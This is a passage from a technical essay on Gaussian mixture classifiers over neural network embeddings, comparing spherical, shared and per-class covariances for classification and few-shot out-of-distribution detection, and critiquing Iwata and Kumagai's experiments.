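$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z + b_j)}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \quad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log\pi_k.$$

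This is exactly the form of a softmax layer. The boundary between two classes is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions. If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms and log-determinants differ between classes and don't cancel, so the boundaries are generally curved.

With a shared spherical covariance $\sigma^2 I$ and equal weights, the rule simplifies further:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|z-\mu_k\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\|z-\mu_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

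The most probable class is the one with the nearest mean. The variance has no effect on that choice, only on how confident it is, and Iwata and Kumagai point out that it plays the role of the temperature in a softmax. Take an embedding at squared distances of 4 and 6 from two class means. The nearer class gets a probability of 0.73 if $\sigma^2$ is 1, 0.99995 if it is 0.1, and 0.52 if it is 10. (With unequal weights the variance can change the label too, because a larger variance shrinks the distance terms but not $\log \pi_k$.)

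This cancellation removes a lot of information about the embedding. Under the spherical model, the class probabilities depend on $z$ only through its position along the directions that connect the class means, and $K$ means span at most $K-1$ directions. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, that leaves at least 503 directions in which an embedding can move any distance without changing the class probabilities, even as its density falls towards zero. Iwata and Kumagai write the top class probability as proportional to the density of the nearest Gaussian, but the proportionality factor, $1/p(z)$, varies between inputs, so the two do not rank inputs in the same way.

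### An encoder can absorb a shared covariance

A shared full covariance has far more parameters than a shared spherical one, yet it adds nothing if the encoder is trainable and ends in a linear layer. With the factorisation $\Sigma = LL^\top$, Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after the linear map $L^{-1}$:

$$(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) = \left\|L^{-1}z - L^{-1}\mu_k\right\|^2.$$

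Suppose the encoder's last layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and all classes share a full covariance $LL^\top$. An encoder that uses $L^{-1}W$ instead can give the same class probabilities with a spherical covariance, so the two models can express the same classifiers.

The same holds for detection, since an invertible linear map doesn't change the ranking by density. So for a fully trainable encoder, the choice that matters is between a shared covariance and separate ones. But training may not find a solution that the encoder can express. A loss that only rewards correct labels under the spherical model doesn't train the encoder to even out the spread in those 503 directions.

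Many image encoders do not end in a linear layer. A ResNet's embedding comes from a ReLU followed by average pooling, and one cannot simply fold $L^{-1}$ into those steps. The classification layer that follows can still absorb the covariance, since its weights can become $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. If the encoder is frozen, one has to estimate $\Sigma$ and apply it afterwards, as the Mahalanobis score does.

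Separate covariances are harder to absorb. Suppose one invertible map $A$ made two of them spherical, so that $A\Sigma_1A^\top = c_1 I$ and $A\Sigma_2A^\top = c_2 I$. Solving for the covariances gives

$$\Sigma_1 = c_1 (A^\top A)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = c_2 (A^\top A)^{-1}.$$

A single linear map can make every class spherical only if the class covariances are already multiples of the same matrix, meaning that the classes' clouds have the same shape and orientation and differ at most in size. A nonlinear encoder has more freedom because it can stretch different regions of its input in different ways.

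### Prototypical networks

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) presents a classifier for tasks with only a few labelled examples of each class. It assumes a shared spherical covariance and trains only the encoder. Each class's prototype is the average of its embedded examples, and a softmax over negative squared distances to the prototypes gives the class probabilities. Each training step draws a random task, with some examples to form the prototypes and others to classify, and adjusts the encoder to make the correct labels more probable.

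This is the formula above with equal weights and a variance of one half. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) describes the same model as a Gaussian mixture with an identity covariance. The two versions differ only in scale, which the encoder can absorb. Snell and colleagues also derive the cancellation and conclude that their classifier is linear in the embedding. They hypothesize that such a simple rule works because the encoder can learn all the nonlinearity the task needs.

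In their experiments, squared Euclidean distance did better than cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. They suggest this is because cosine distance does not correspond to a mixture density the way squared Euclidean distance does. But Mahalanobis distance also corresponds to one, and they did not test it, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a full covariance would have done better. Iwata and Kumagai later made a similar comparison and found that per-class full covariances classified about as well as the prototypical network when they trained both encoders on the label loss.

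### Two clusters with different shapes

A small example shows how a covariance that is wrong for both classes can still give the right labels. Let two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (6, 0). The first is wide horizontally and narrow vertically, with covariance diag(4, 0.25), and the second is the reverse, with diag(0.25, 4). The shared covariance is their average, 2.125 times the identity, so no linear map is needed to make it spherical. Both per-class determinants are 1, so the log-determinants are zero and the label depends only on the squared distances.

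| Point | Shared covariance: squared distance to first, second class | Per-class covariance: squared distance to first, second class |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.88, 7.53 | 1, 64 |
| (0, 2) | 1.88, 18.82 | 16, 145 |
| (3.5, 0) | 5.76, 2.94 | 3.06, 25 |

Both models assign the first two points to the first class, but the points are very different for detection. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the class mean in the wide direction, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away in the narrow direction. Under the full covariance, (0, 2) therefore has a squared distance of 16, which only about one class member in 3,000 exceeds. The shared model gives both points a squared distance of 1.88, slightly below the class members' average of 2, so no threshold on its score can reject (0, 2) and keep (2, 0).

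The third point, (3.5, 0), changes class between the two models. The shared model's boundary is the vertical line halfway between the means, at 3, so the point falls in the second class. The per-class model assigns it to the first class, because it is 1.75 standard deviations from the first mean and five from the second. The per-class boundary is a hyperbola that crosses the horizontal axis at 4.8 and 8, so points far to the right are also assigned to the wider first class.

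With the wrong covariance, the shared model mislabels about 3.3% of inputs here, compared with about 0.6% for the per-class model. This gap shrinks as the classes move apart. When the second mean is at (12, 0), the shared model's error drops to 0.07%, but the point (0, 2) still has a squared distance of 1.88 under the shared model and 16 under the per-class model. An encoder that pushes classes far apart makes the choice of covariance almost irrelevant for labels without making the density any more accurate.

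### Neural collapse

Prototypical networks have the nearest-mean rule built in. Ordinary classifiers have a last layer with freely chosen weights, and under some conditions they approach the same rule anyway. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets and kept going long after the training error had reached zero. They describe four changes during this final phase:

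1. The embeddings of each class's training images draw together, until the variation within classes is negligible next to the distances between class means.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as wide as possible. For ten classes that is about 96 degrees.
3. The last layer's weight vectors line up with these centred means.
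4. The network's label agrees more and more often with the nearest class mean. On test images, too, the share of disagreements tended to zero.

Papyan and colleagues also prove that the first two properties imply the other two, if the last layer is optimal for squared error or separates the classes with the widest possible margin. Write $m_k$ for the centred mean $\mu_k - \mu_G$, where $\mu_G$ is the overall mean. Once the weights line up with the means, the last layer chooses the class with the largest product $m_k^\top(z-\mu_G)$. The squared distance to a class mean is

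$$\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = \|z-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,m_k^\top(z-\mu_G) + \|m_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for all classes, and so is the last, because the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product.

This is a good reason to expect the nearest-mean rule to work on a well-trained classifier, but it is not evidence that the class clouds are spherical, because the final step relies on the arrangement of the means and not on the shape of the clouds. A cloud can shrink towards a point and still be a hundred times longer than it is wide. Once the cloud is tiny, its shape has little effect on the labels. But Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the remaining spread, so a detector based on it still depends on the shape.

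The collapse is also less complete on new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data from the same source and on transfer to new tasks. If the training embeddings are tighter than those of new images from the same classes, a covariance estimated from them will be too small. Papyan and colleagues used balanced classes and trained only with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) finds that the choice of training algorithm affects whether collapse appears. Detection methods still commonly start from neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, uses the variance of an input's Mahalanobis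 distances to the classes.

### The best mixture for labels and the best for density

So far the question has been which covariance a model should have. How one fits the model matters as well, because the likelihood that Gaussian discriminant analysis maximises has two parts:

$$\log q(k, z) = \log q(k \mid z) + \log q(z).$$

The first part increases with the probability of the correct label, and the second increases with the density at the training embeddings. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one component per class need not maximise both. The two parts have equal and opposite slopes where their sum is at its maximum, so unless both slopes are zero, a small step that increases one part decreases the other.

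They are both zero if the classes form well-separated clusters. The conflict comes from overlapping classes and wrong labels. For a label to be uncertain at some point, two Gaussians must overlap there. This can require them to be wider than the data, which makes them loose estimates of the density.

On the synthetic data with 4% wrong labels, the average negative log probability of the correct label was 0.179 for a model fitted only to predict labels and 0.217 for Gaussian discriminant analysis. The average negative log density was 5.30 for the label-fitted model, 4.76 for discriminant analysis, and 4.71 for a mixture fitted only to the embeddings. Lower is better for both measures. But the label-fitted model used a shared covariance and discriminant analysis used one per class, so the difference in label probability may reflect the covariance as well as the objective.

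With a real network, the softmax and the Gaussians differ more in their confidence than in the labels they assign. On CIFAR-10, the softmax layer of a Wide ResNet classified 95.98% of test images correctly, and per-class Gaussians on the same embeddings classified 95.86%. The calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) was 2.29 percentage points for the softmax and 4.13 for the Gaussians, although the Gaussians were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, and the proposition gives reason to expect a larger difference on data where the correct label is often in doubt. The proposition applies to shared covariances as much as to separate ones.

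### New classes on a fixed encoder

The argument for a spherical covariance assumes that the encoder was trained on the classes being classified, so training could shape their embeddings. This assumption fails for classes added after training, and a richer covariance has improved classification in that setting.

Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, started from CNAPS, a few-shot classifier with a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. A second network looks at the examples in each new task and sets scaling and shifting factors inside the encoder, so the encoder is neither frozen nor free to change in every way. Bateni and colleagues replaced the classifier on top with the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, and called the result Simple CNAPS. With only a handful of examples per class they could not estimate a covariance outright,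 so they blended three matrices:

$$Q_k = \lambda_k \Sigma_k + (1-\lambda_k)\,\Sigma + \beta I, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+1}.$$

Here $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of class $k$, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all examples in the task. For a class with one example, $\Sigma_k$ is zero, so the estimate is half of $\Sigma$ plus the constant $\beta$ term. For a class with nine examples, $\Sigma_k$ gets a weight of nine tenths.

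Simple CNAPS classified 72.2% of images correctly across 13 datasets, compared with 69.6% for the same system with squared Euclidean distance and 65.9% for the original CNAPS. Its advantage over Euclidean distance was 2.1 points on the eight datasets that also supplied training tasks and 3.4 points on the five that did not. This fits the idea that a full covariance helps most where the encoder has had the least chance to adapt.

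Bateni and colleagues present this as evidence against the common view that a sufficiently complex encoder can adapt to any distance, but it is only partial evidence. Their encoder could scale and shift its internal features for each task but could not apply an arbitrary linear map, which the absorption argument requires. A covariance estimated afresh for each task can also differ from task to task, while a linear layer learned in training stays the same. Their main comparison also doesn't include a version with only the task-wide covariance, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving each class its own covariance.

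Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) did separate the two effects in *FeCAM*. They studied class-incremental learning, where classes arrive in batches and the images from earlier batches are no longer available. They trained a ResNet-18 on the first batch, which held half the classes, then froze it and from then on classified images by distance to the class means. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the initial stage and five later batches.

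| Dataset | Euclidean | Shared full covariance | Per-class full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 54.1 | 56.0 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 72.2 | 75.8 | 78.3 |

Both steps helped on every dataset. In a simpler test with 50 old and 50 new classes of CIFAR-100, Euclidean distance did very well on the old classes, which the encoder had been trained on, but Mahalanobis distance did far better on the new ones. Training had made the old classes' embeddings compact and round, while the new classes' embeddings were more spread out and less evenly spread across directions.

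The per-class figures depend heavily on three corrections. Goswami and colleagues take the square root of every coordinate to make skewed distributions more Gaussian, apply shrinkage to each covariance, and then rescale it so that every variance equals 1. Without these steps, the per-class covariance scored 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The first two raised this to 62.8%, still below the 66.6% of Euclidean distance on square-rooted coordinates, and the third raised it to 70.9%. Per-class variances without correlations, with a similar rescaling, scored 66.9%, so nearly all the gain over Euclidean distance came from the correlations.

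The third step matters so much partly because FeCAM's distance leaves out the log-determinant. Without that term, wide classes seem close to everything, and on a frozen encoder the new classes are the wide ones. Setting every variance to 1 removes most of this advantage, but it also discards each class's spread in each coordinate. In the two-cluster example, the rule that classified best in these experiments would turn both covariances into the identity matrix, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) would again be equally far from the first mean.

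## Does few-shot detection need a full covariance for each class?

Iwata and Kumagai concluded that predicting labels needs only a shared spherical covariance, while detection needs a full covariance for each class. They based this on tasks with five labelled examples per class. One of their motivating cases is a newly opened factory, which has records of only a few failures of each known type but must still detect new types. An encoder can learn from older factories, which have plenty of records, although of different failures.

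### Learning an encoder from many small tasks

This approach is called meta-learning: a network trains on many small tasks so that it does well on new ones. All tasks share one encoder, and only the mixture changes from task to task. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a training task at random and draw a few labelled examples of each of its classes.
2. Draw more inputs from the same task as in-distribution queries, and inputs from other tasks as OOD queries.
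3. Embed the examples and fit one Gaussian per class to them in closed form.
4. Score each query by its negative log density under the mixture.
5. Adjust the encoder so that the scores separate the two groups of queries better.

The covariance of class $k$, which has $n_k$ examples, is

$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\left(\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top + \beta I\right).$$

The positive number $\beta$ is learned along with the encoder. The smaller it is, the more a class's examples determine the shape of its covariance. When $\beta$ is large, every class has nearly the same spherical covariance, as in a prototypical network.

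The last step needs a version of AUROC that has a slope. Ordinary AUROC counts the pairs in which the OOD query has the higher score, and a count doesn't respond to small changes in the encoder. Iwata and Kumagai replace the count with a sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$\frac{1}{N_O N_I}\sum_{o=1}^{N_O}\sum_{i=1}^{N_I}\sigma\big(S(x_o)-S(x_i)\big),$$

where $o$ runs over the $N_O$ OOD queries and $i$ over the $N_I$ in-distribution ones. If the OOD query scores higher by 2, the pair contributes 0.88, and if it scores lower by 2, the pair contributes 0.12. Since the mixture comes from a formula and not from an iterative search, the gradient passes straight through it to the encoder and to $\beta$. Only training uses OOD inputs. A new task needs nothing but its few labelled examples.

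### The experiments

Four of the six datasets supplied both training and test classes: Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), Miniimagenet (photographs in 100 classes), Patent (Japanese patents as word counts) and Dmoz (web pages as word counts). In each, 60% of the classes were used for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have too few classes to split this way, so the encoder for both was trained on Miniimagenet images reduced in size. Each of these two datasets supplied the OOD inputs for the other.

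Each test task had five known classes with five examples each, and one foreign class. The queries were five new inputs from each of the six classes. Iwata and Kumagai averaged over 64 tasks and repeated the experiment with five splits of the data. The encoder was a small convolutional network for images and a three-layer network with 256 outputs for text.

The table gives the AUROCs. The "class probability" score is the negative of the highest class probability. ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant) adds a temperature and shifts each input slightly to raise this probability.

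| Model and score | Encoder trained on | Omniglot | Miniimagenet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Patent | Dmoz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full per-class, density | AUROC | 0.992 | 0.673 | 0.619 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.828 |
| Full per-class, density | Labels | 0.990 | 0.621 | 0.471 | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| Spherical, class probability | AUROC | 0.980 | 0.185 | 0.351 | 0.274 | 0.827 | 0.783 |
| Spherical, class probability | Labels | 0.888 | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.369 | 0.737 | 0.705 |
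| Spherical, class probability with ODIN | Labels | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.799 | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Shared full, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.520 | 0.623 | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.826 |
| One Gaussian without labels, density | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.539 | 0.626 | 0.984 | 0.878 | 0.828 |
| Kernel density without labels | AUROC | 0.858 | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.655 |
| Distance to overall mean | AUROC | 0.832 | 0.528 | 0.462 | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.619 |

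The next table gives the share of in-distribution queries that each model labelled correctly. Guessing would give 0.2.

| Model | Encoder trained on | Omniglot | Miniimagenet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Patent | Dmoz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full per-class | AUROC | 0.995 | 0.555 | 0.497 | 0.276 | 0.880 | 0.816 |
| Full per-class | Labels | 0.994 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 0.269 | 0.868 | 0.822 |
| Spherical | AUROC | 0.995 | 0.293 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.879 | 0.825 |
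| Spherical | Labels | 0.994 | 0.590 | 0.489 | 0.270 | 0.887 | 0.823 |
| Spherical with ODIN | Labels | 0.991 | 0.589 | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.883 | 0.821 |
| Shared full | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 0.275 | 0.905 | 0.839 |

Iwata and Kumagai's conclusion combines two comparisons of the full and spherical models. The two classify about equally well with label-trained encoders, differing by at most 0.02. With encoders trained on AUROC, the full model is better at detecting out-of-distribution examples on all six datasets.

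The half about classification holds, although a spherical covariance was only good enough, not the best, on the two text datasets. The shared full covariance classified best there, at 0.905 and 0.839, even though its encoder had been trained for detection.

Training for detection helps. With the covariance and the score unchanged, training on AUROC instead of the label loss raised the full model's result by about 0.05 on Miniimagenet and Patent, 0.04 on Dmoz and 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

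### The score changed along with the covariance

The claim about detection has much weaker support, because the full-covariance and spherical models use different scores as well as different covariances. The spherical model is scored by class probabilities, which don't measure how far an input is from all the classes, so it may have detected less well because of its covariance, its score, or both.

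| Covariance | Highest class probability | Density or nearest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared spherical, one mean per class | Tested | Not tested |
| Shared full | Not tested | Tested |
| Per-class full | Not tested | Tested |

The training loss also acts differently on the highest class probability and the log density. With five classes, the highest class probability lies between 0.2 and 1, so the scores of two inputs differ by at most 0.8. The sigmoid maps that difference to a value between 0.31 and 0.69, so even a correctly ordered pair contributes at most 0.69. Log densities can differ by hundreds, so the smooth AUROC computed from them comes close to counting the correctly ordered pairs.

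Some of the spherical results look like a malfunction. On Miniimagenet, the spherical model trained on AUROC has an AUROC of 0.185, which means it separates the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of its score would give 0.815, far above the full model's 0.673. The standard error over the five splits is only 0.014, so a single failed run can't be the cause. A fault in the training or in the sign of the score seems more likely to me than a limit of spherical covariances, although the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

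The ODIN variant has a different problem, which is that it ranked CIFAR-10's photographs as more normal than SVHN's house numbers whichever dataset the labelled examples came from. Its AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and for SVHN against CIFAR-10 add up to 0.998, while those of a score that ignored the examples altogether would add up to 1. The full model's AUROCs add up to 1.608.

### Other distances and densities come close

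The Mahalanobis score with a shared covariance is a fairer comparison, because it also measures distance from the classes and its encoder was also trained on AUROC. The full model clearly outperforms it only on Miniimagenet, where it scores 0.673 against 0.520. The difference is 0.003 on Omniglot and at most 0.004 in either direction on the other four datasets.

Even the Miniimagenet result is hard to interpret. The Mahalanobis model classified only 31.9% of queries correctly, compared with 55.5% for the full model. But when trained on shrunken Miniimagenet images and tested on CIFAR-10, the same method classified almost as well as the full model, at 49.1% against 49.7%. Its encoder may have trained badly on the larger images. If a shared covariance makes training less reliable, that is a drawback, but it would not show that the classes need separate covariances at test time.

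A single Gaussian fitted to all 25 examples, without their labels, also scores within 0.007 of the full model on every dataset except Miniimagenet. On SVHN it reaches 0.984. No model classified more than 28% of the SVHN digits correctly, so the embeddings barely separate the digits. The task is essentially to tell house numbers from photographs, so the shape of each digit's distribution can hardly matter.

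The same table has better evidence that covariance matters for detection, although Iwata and Kumagai don't use it this way. Distance to the overall mean, which is the score a single spherical Gaussian would give, does far worse than the single fitted Gaussian (0.718 against 0.984 on SVHN, and 0.693 against 0.878 on Patent). Kernel density estimation falls short by similar amounts. In its usual form, it places a small spherical Gaussian on each example, which makes it a spherical mixture with 25 components. Estimating a covariance from the task's examples therefore seems to help a great deal, but one covariance for the whole task gives most of the benefit.

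Neither of these spherical scores uses the class means, so the comparison still lacks a spherical mixture with one component per class. A single sphere has to cover all five classes and the space between them, but such a mixture would not have to cover that space.

### How full is a covariance from five examples?

Five points span at most four directions around their mean, so the sum of outer products in the formula for $\Sigma_k$ has rank at most four. The variance in every other direction depends only on $\beta$. For the 256-dimensional text embeddings, this makes each full covariance spherical in at least 252 directions.

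The effect on the score is easy to write down. Let $s_i$ be the nonzero eigenvalues of the sum of outer products, and $a_i$ the component of $z-\mu_k$ along the corresponding eigenvector. With five examples, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$\frac{5}{\beta}\left[\|z-\mu_k\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{s_i}{s_i+\beta}\,a_i^2\right].$$

This is the ordinary squared distance, except that up to four directions count for less. In a direction where the examples' scatter is nine times $\beta$, the contribution is reduced by 90%. If an input's deviation from the mean were spread evenly over 256 directions, those four would contain only 1.6% of its squared length.

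The discount can still matter if the encoder puts the variation within a class into those few directions. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the discount becomes complete, and the score mostly measures the distance from $z$ to the four-dimensional flat surface through the five examples, which is very different from the distance to their mean. A full covariance can therefore be close to spherical or far from it, depending on the learned $\beta$ and the encoder.

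Pooling the examples makes it possible to estimate variance in more directions. A shared covariance estimated from five classes of five examples can have rank 20, and a single Gaussian's can have rank 24. This may partly explain why both do so well. They lose the differences between classes, but they cover about five or six times as many directions as a per-class covariance.

### What experiment would separate the explanations?

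To settle the question, an experiment would fit four mixtures to the same examples, embedded by one encoder, with shared spherical, per-class spherical, shared full and per-class full covariances. It would score each mixture both by highest class probability and by density. If the shared spherical mixture did nearly as well as the per-class full one when both used density, the choice of score would explain most of Iwata and Kumagai's result. If per-class covariances still beat a shared one, their conclusion would hold. Since an encoder adapts to the covariance it trains with, the experiment should be repeated with encoders trained under each of the four, each with its own tuned $\beta$.

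Several groups have run parts of this experiment, most of them before Iwata and Kumagai's paper. In *One Representation to Rule Them All*, Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021) tested MinDist, the plain distance to the nearest class mean. For five classes, this is almost the same as scoring by the density of a shared spherical mixture, because summing over the classes adds at most 1.6 nats to the log-density. Their tasks also had five classes with five examples each. On Omniglot, MinDist had an AUROC of 0.959 with a four-layer encoder and 0.995 with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

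Iwata and Kumagai's label-trained models, also with a four-layer encoder, scored 0.888 with spherical class probabilities and 0.990 with full-covariance density. The two studies are only roughly comparable because their image sizes and mixes of foreign classes differ. If they were fully comparable, MinDist would close about two thirds of the gap between those scores without changing the covariance.

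The two studies report very different results for another method, LCBO, in which a small network scores each pair of class mean and embedding. On Omniglot with a four-layer encoder, Kvinge and colleagues report 0.991 for it, while Iwata and Kumagai report 0.559. This is another reason to be cautious about the low results for competing methods in Iwata and Kumagai's table. Changing the encoder also had a larger effect than most changes to the covariance. On CIFAR-100, replacing the four-layer network with the ResNet-18 raised MinDist from 0.672 to 0.886.

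The highest class probability can be a respectable baseline when examples are scarce. In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that many newer detectors failed to beat it on few-shot tasks from CIFAR-100 and Miniimagenet. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training data do worse when they have only a few examples to compute them from. We can't tell from this result how a spherical density would have done on the same embeddings.

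### Changing the covariance while keeping the score

Liu, Kang and colleagues had already argued in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020) that a shared spherical covariance suits classification better than detection. Training can shape the known classes into spherical clusters of equal size, but it can't control where the embeddings of unseen classes land. The best boundary between known and unknown inputs can therefore differ from class to class, even when all the known clusters have the same shape and size.

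On its own, a separate diagonal covariance for each class made almost no difference to detection on Miniimagenet. A small network predicted each covariance from the examples. With five examples per class, the AUROC was 0.660 for Euclidean distance and 0.665 for the per-class version, each with a margin of error of about 0.007. With one example, the values were 0.589 and 0.587.

The result changed when training included queries from unseen classes and a loss that pushed their class probabilities towards uniform. With five examples, Euclidean distance then reached 0.679 and the per-class covariance reached 0.699. Liu and colleagues describe rejecting inputs by low class probability and by large distance to the nearest mean, so it isn't clear which rule produced these figures. Still, this gain of 0.02, which needed only a diagonal covariance, is the best support from outside Iwata and Kumagai's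 paper for giving each class its own covariance.

The appendix of *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest match to the missing comparison. Its models include spherical prototypical networks and networks with a separate covariance for each class, either diagonal or diagonal plus a matrix of rank one to eight. The paper scores them all by energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class outputs. For these models, energy equals the log density of the mixture up to a constant, so here the spherical model also gets a density score.

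The spherical and per-class models have nearly identical AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is another measure of how well a score ranks the two groups. With five classes and five examples each, the spherical network and all the per-class versions reached 0.994 on Omniglot. On Miniimagenet, the spherical network scored 0.596, or 0.602 with a constraint on its weights that the per-class models also used. The per-class models scored 0.602 to 0.611, and some of these figures have standard deviations as large as the differences.

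The difference was small even when the classes were elliptical. In one synthetic test, Willette and colleagues drew ten classes from two-dimensional Gaussians with random shapes and used uniform noise as the out-of-distribution data. The spherical network had an AUROC of 0.950, and the per-class versions had AUROCs between 0.954 and 0.956. An encoder can reshape the classes before the mixture is applied, so the form of the covariance matters less.

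The per-class covariances in these experiments come from a network that learned to predict them across many tasks. When Willette and colleagues instead computed each class's covariance from its own few examples, with a learned diagonal term added, the AUPR fell to 0.482 on Omniglot. This may not count against Iwata and Kumagai's approach, because the same model's AUROC on the synthetic datasets was between 0.07 and 0.18. Its ranking was reversed, so the adaptation may be faulty. The reversed spherical scores in Iwata and Kumagai's table are suspect for the same reason. Estimating a covariance from a few examples is still difficult. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, found that diagonal and shrunken estimates of a shared covariance beat the raw estimate with five examples per class.

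Willette and colleagues trained their encoders on labels, so they did not test an encoder trained for detection through a covariance fitted to the examples. Iwata and Kumagai's gain on Miniimagenet came from such an encoder, and Liu and colleagues saw a clear gain only after adding unseen classes to the training. Separate covariances may therefore help mainly when the encoder learns to use them.

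## How many examples does a full covariance need?

Five examples cannot determine a full covariance, and even a thousand may be too few. At $D=768$, a common size for transformer embeddings, one full covariance matrix has 295,296 parameters, so separate matrices for ImageNet's thousand classes have about 295 million. Each class has about 1,300 training images, whose embeddings contain about a million numbers, or 3.4 per parameter. If all the classes share one covariance, their combined data provide about 3,400 numbers per parameter.

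### Directions with no variance

The deviations of $n$ examples from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions and the estimated covariance has rank at most $n-1$. If $n$ does not exceed the embedding dimension $D$, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction and the matrix has no inverse. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with a 512-dimensional embedding, every per-class covariance has zero variance in at least 13 independent directions.

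Some software then falls back on the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and ignores directions with zero variance. *High dimensionality* (2019), a paper on data with more variables than observations, shows that this gives an ordinary Mahalanobis distance within the space the sample spans. This distance is poorly suited to detection because an input can move any distance in the ignored directions without changing its score. If $n$ examples span $n-1$ directions, they also all lie at the same squared distance from their mean, $(n-1)^2/n$, so the score cannot distinguish typical training examples from odd ones.

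### Inversion magnifies the error

Having more examples than dimensions makes the matrix invertible but not accurate. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains the problem in one dimension. If the mean is known, the usual estimate $s^2$ of a variance $\sigma^2$ from $n$ observations is correct on average, but $1/s^2$ averages $n/(n-2)$ times $1/\sigma^2$. With ten observations, that average is 25% too high. This happens because a variance estimate that is 50% too low doubles the reciprocal, while one that is 50% too high reduces it by only a third.

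A second problem in many dimensions is that some directions show little variance in the sample by chance. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, prove that the eigenvalues of a sample covariance (its variances along uncorrelated directions) are more spread out on average than the true ones, with the largest too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample eigenvalues from 1,300 examples in 768 dimensions run from about 0.05 to 3.1. A squared deviation along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue then counts about 19 times as much as it should.

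*Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Friedman, 1988) explains that the scores of Gaussian classifiers depend most heavily on the directions with the smallest sample variance, which the bias distorts most. The distortion is worst when the true variances are similar and milder when they differ widely.

### How far away does a new input look?

For Gaussian data the average effect has an exact formula. Let the covariance estimate divide by $n-1$ (dividing by $n$, as in the earlier formulas, changes the distances below by at most 0.2%). A new embedding's deviation from the estimated mean has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, because the embedding and the mean both vary. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024), a paper on evaluating forecasts, gives the other two facts needed. The sample mean and covariance are independent, and the inverse covariance follows an inverse-Wishart distribution,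 whose average here is $(n-1)/(n-D-2)$ times $\Sigma^{-1}$ if $n > D+2$. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2_{\text{new}}\big] = D\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-1}{n-D-2}.$$

The training embeddings average $D(n-1)/n$, whatever their distribution. A new input from the same class therefore looks farther away than the training data by a factor of $(n+1)/(n-D-2)$. For a covariance shared by $K$ classes with $N$ examples in total, $n-1$ becomes $N-K$:

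$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2_{\text{new}}\big] = D\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{N-K}{N-K-D-1}.$$

| Training data | Images per class | $D$ | Training average, per-class | New input, per-class | New input, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,300 | 768 | 767 | 1,884 | 769 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 512 | 571 | 517 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | No inverse | No inverse | 518 |

Per-class covariances inflate the distance by a factor of about 2.5 on ImageNet and 1.11 on CIFAR-10. Pooling the classes nearly removes the inflation in all three cases, though the calculation assumes that the classes have the same covariance. To keep the factor below 1.1 without pooling, each class needs about eleven examples per dimension, or roughly 8,500 at $D=768$.

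### What the inflation costs a detector

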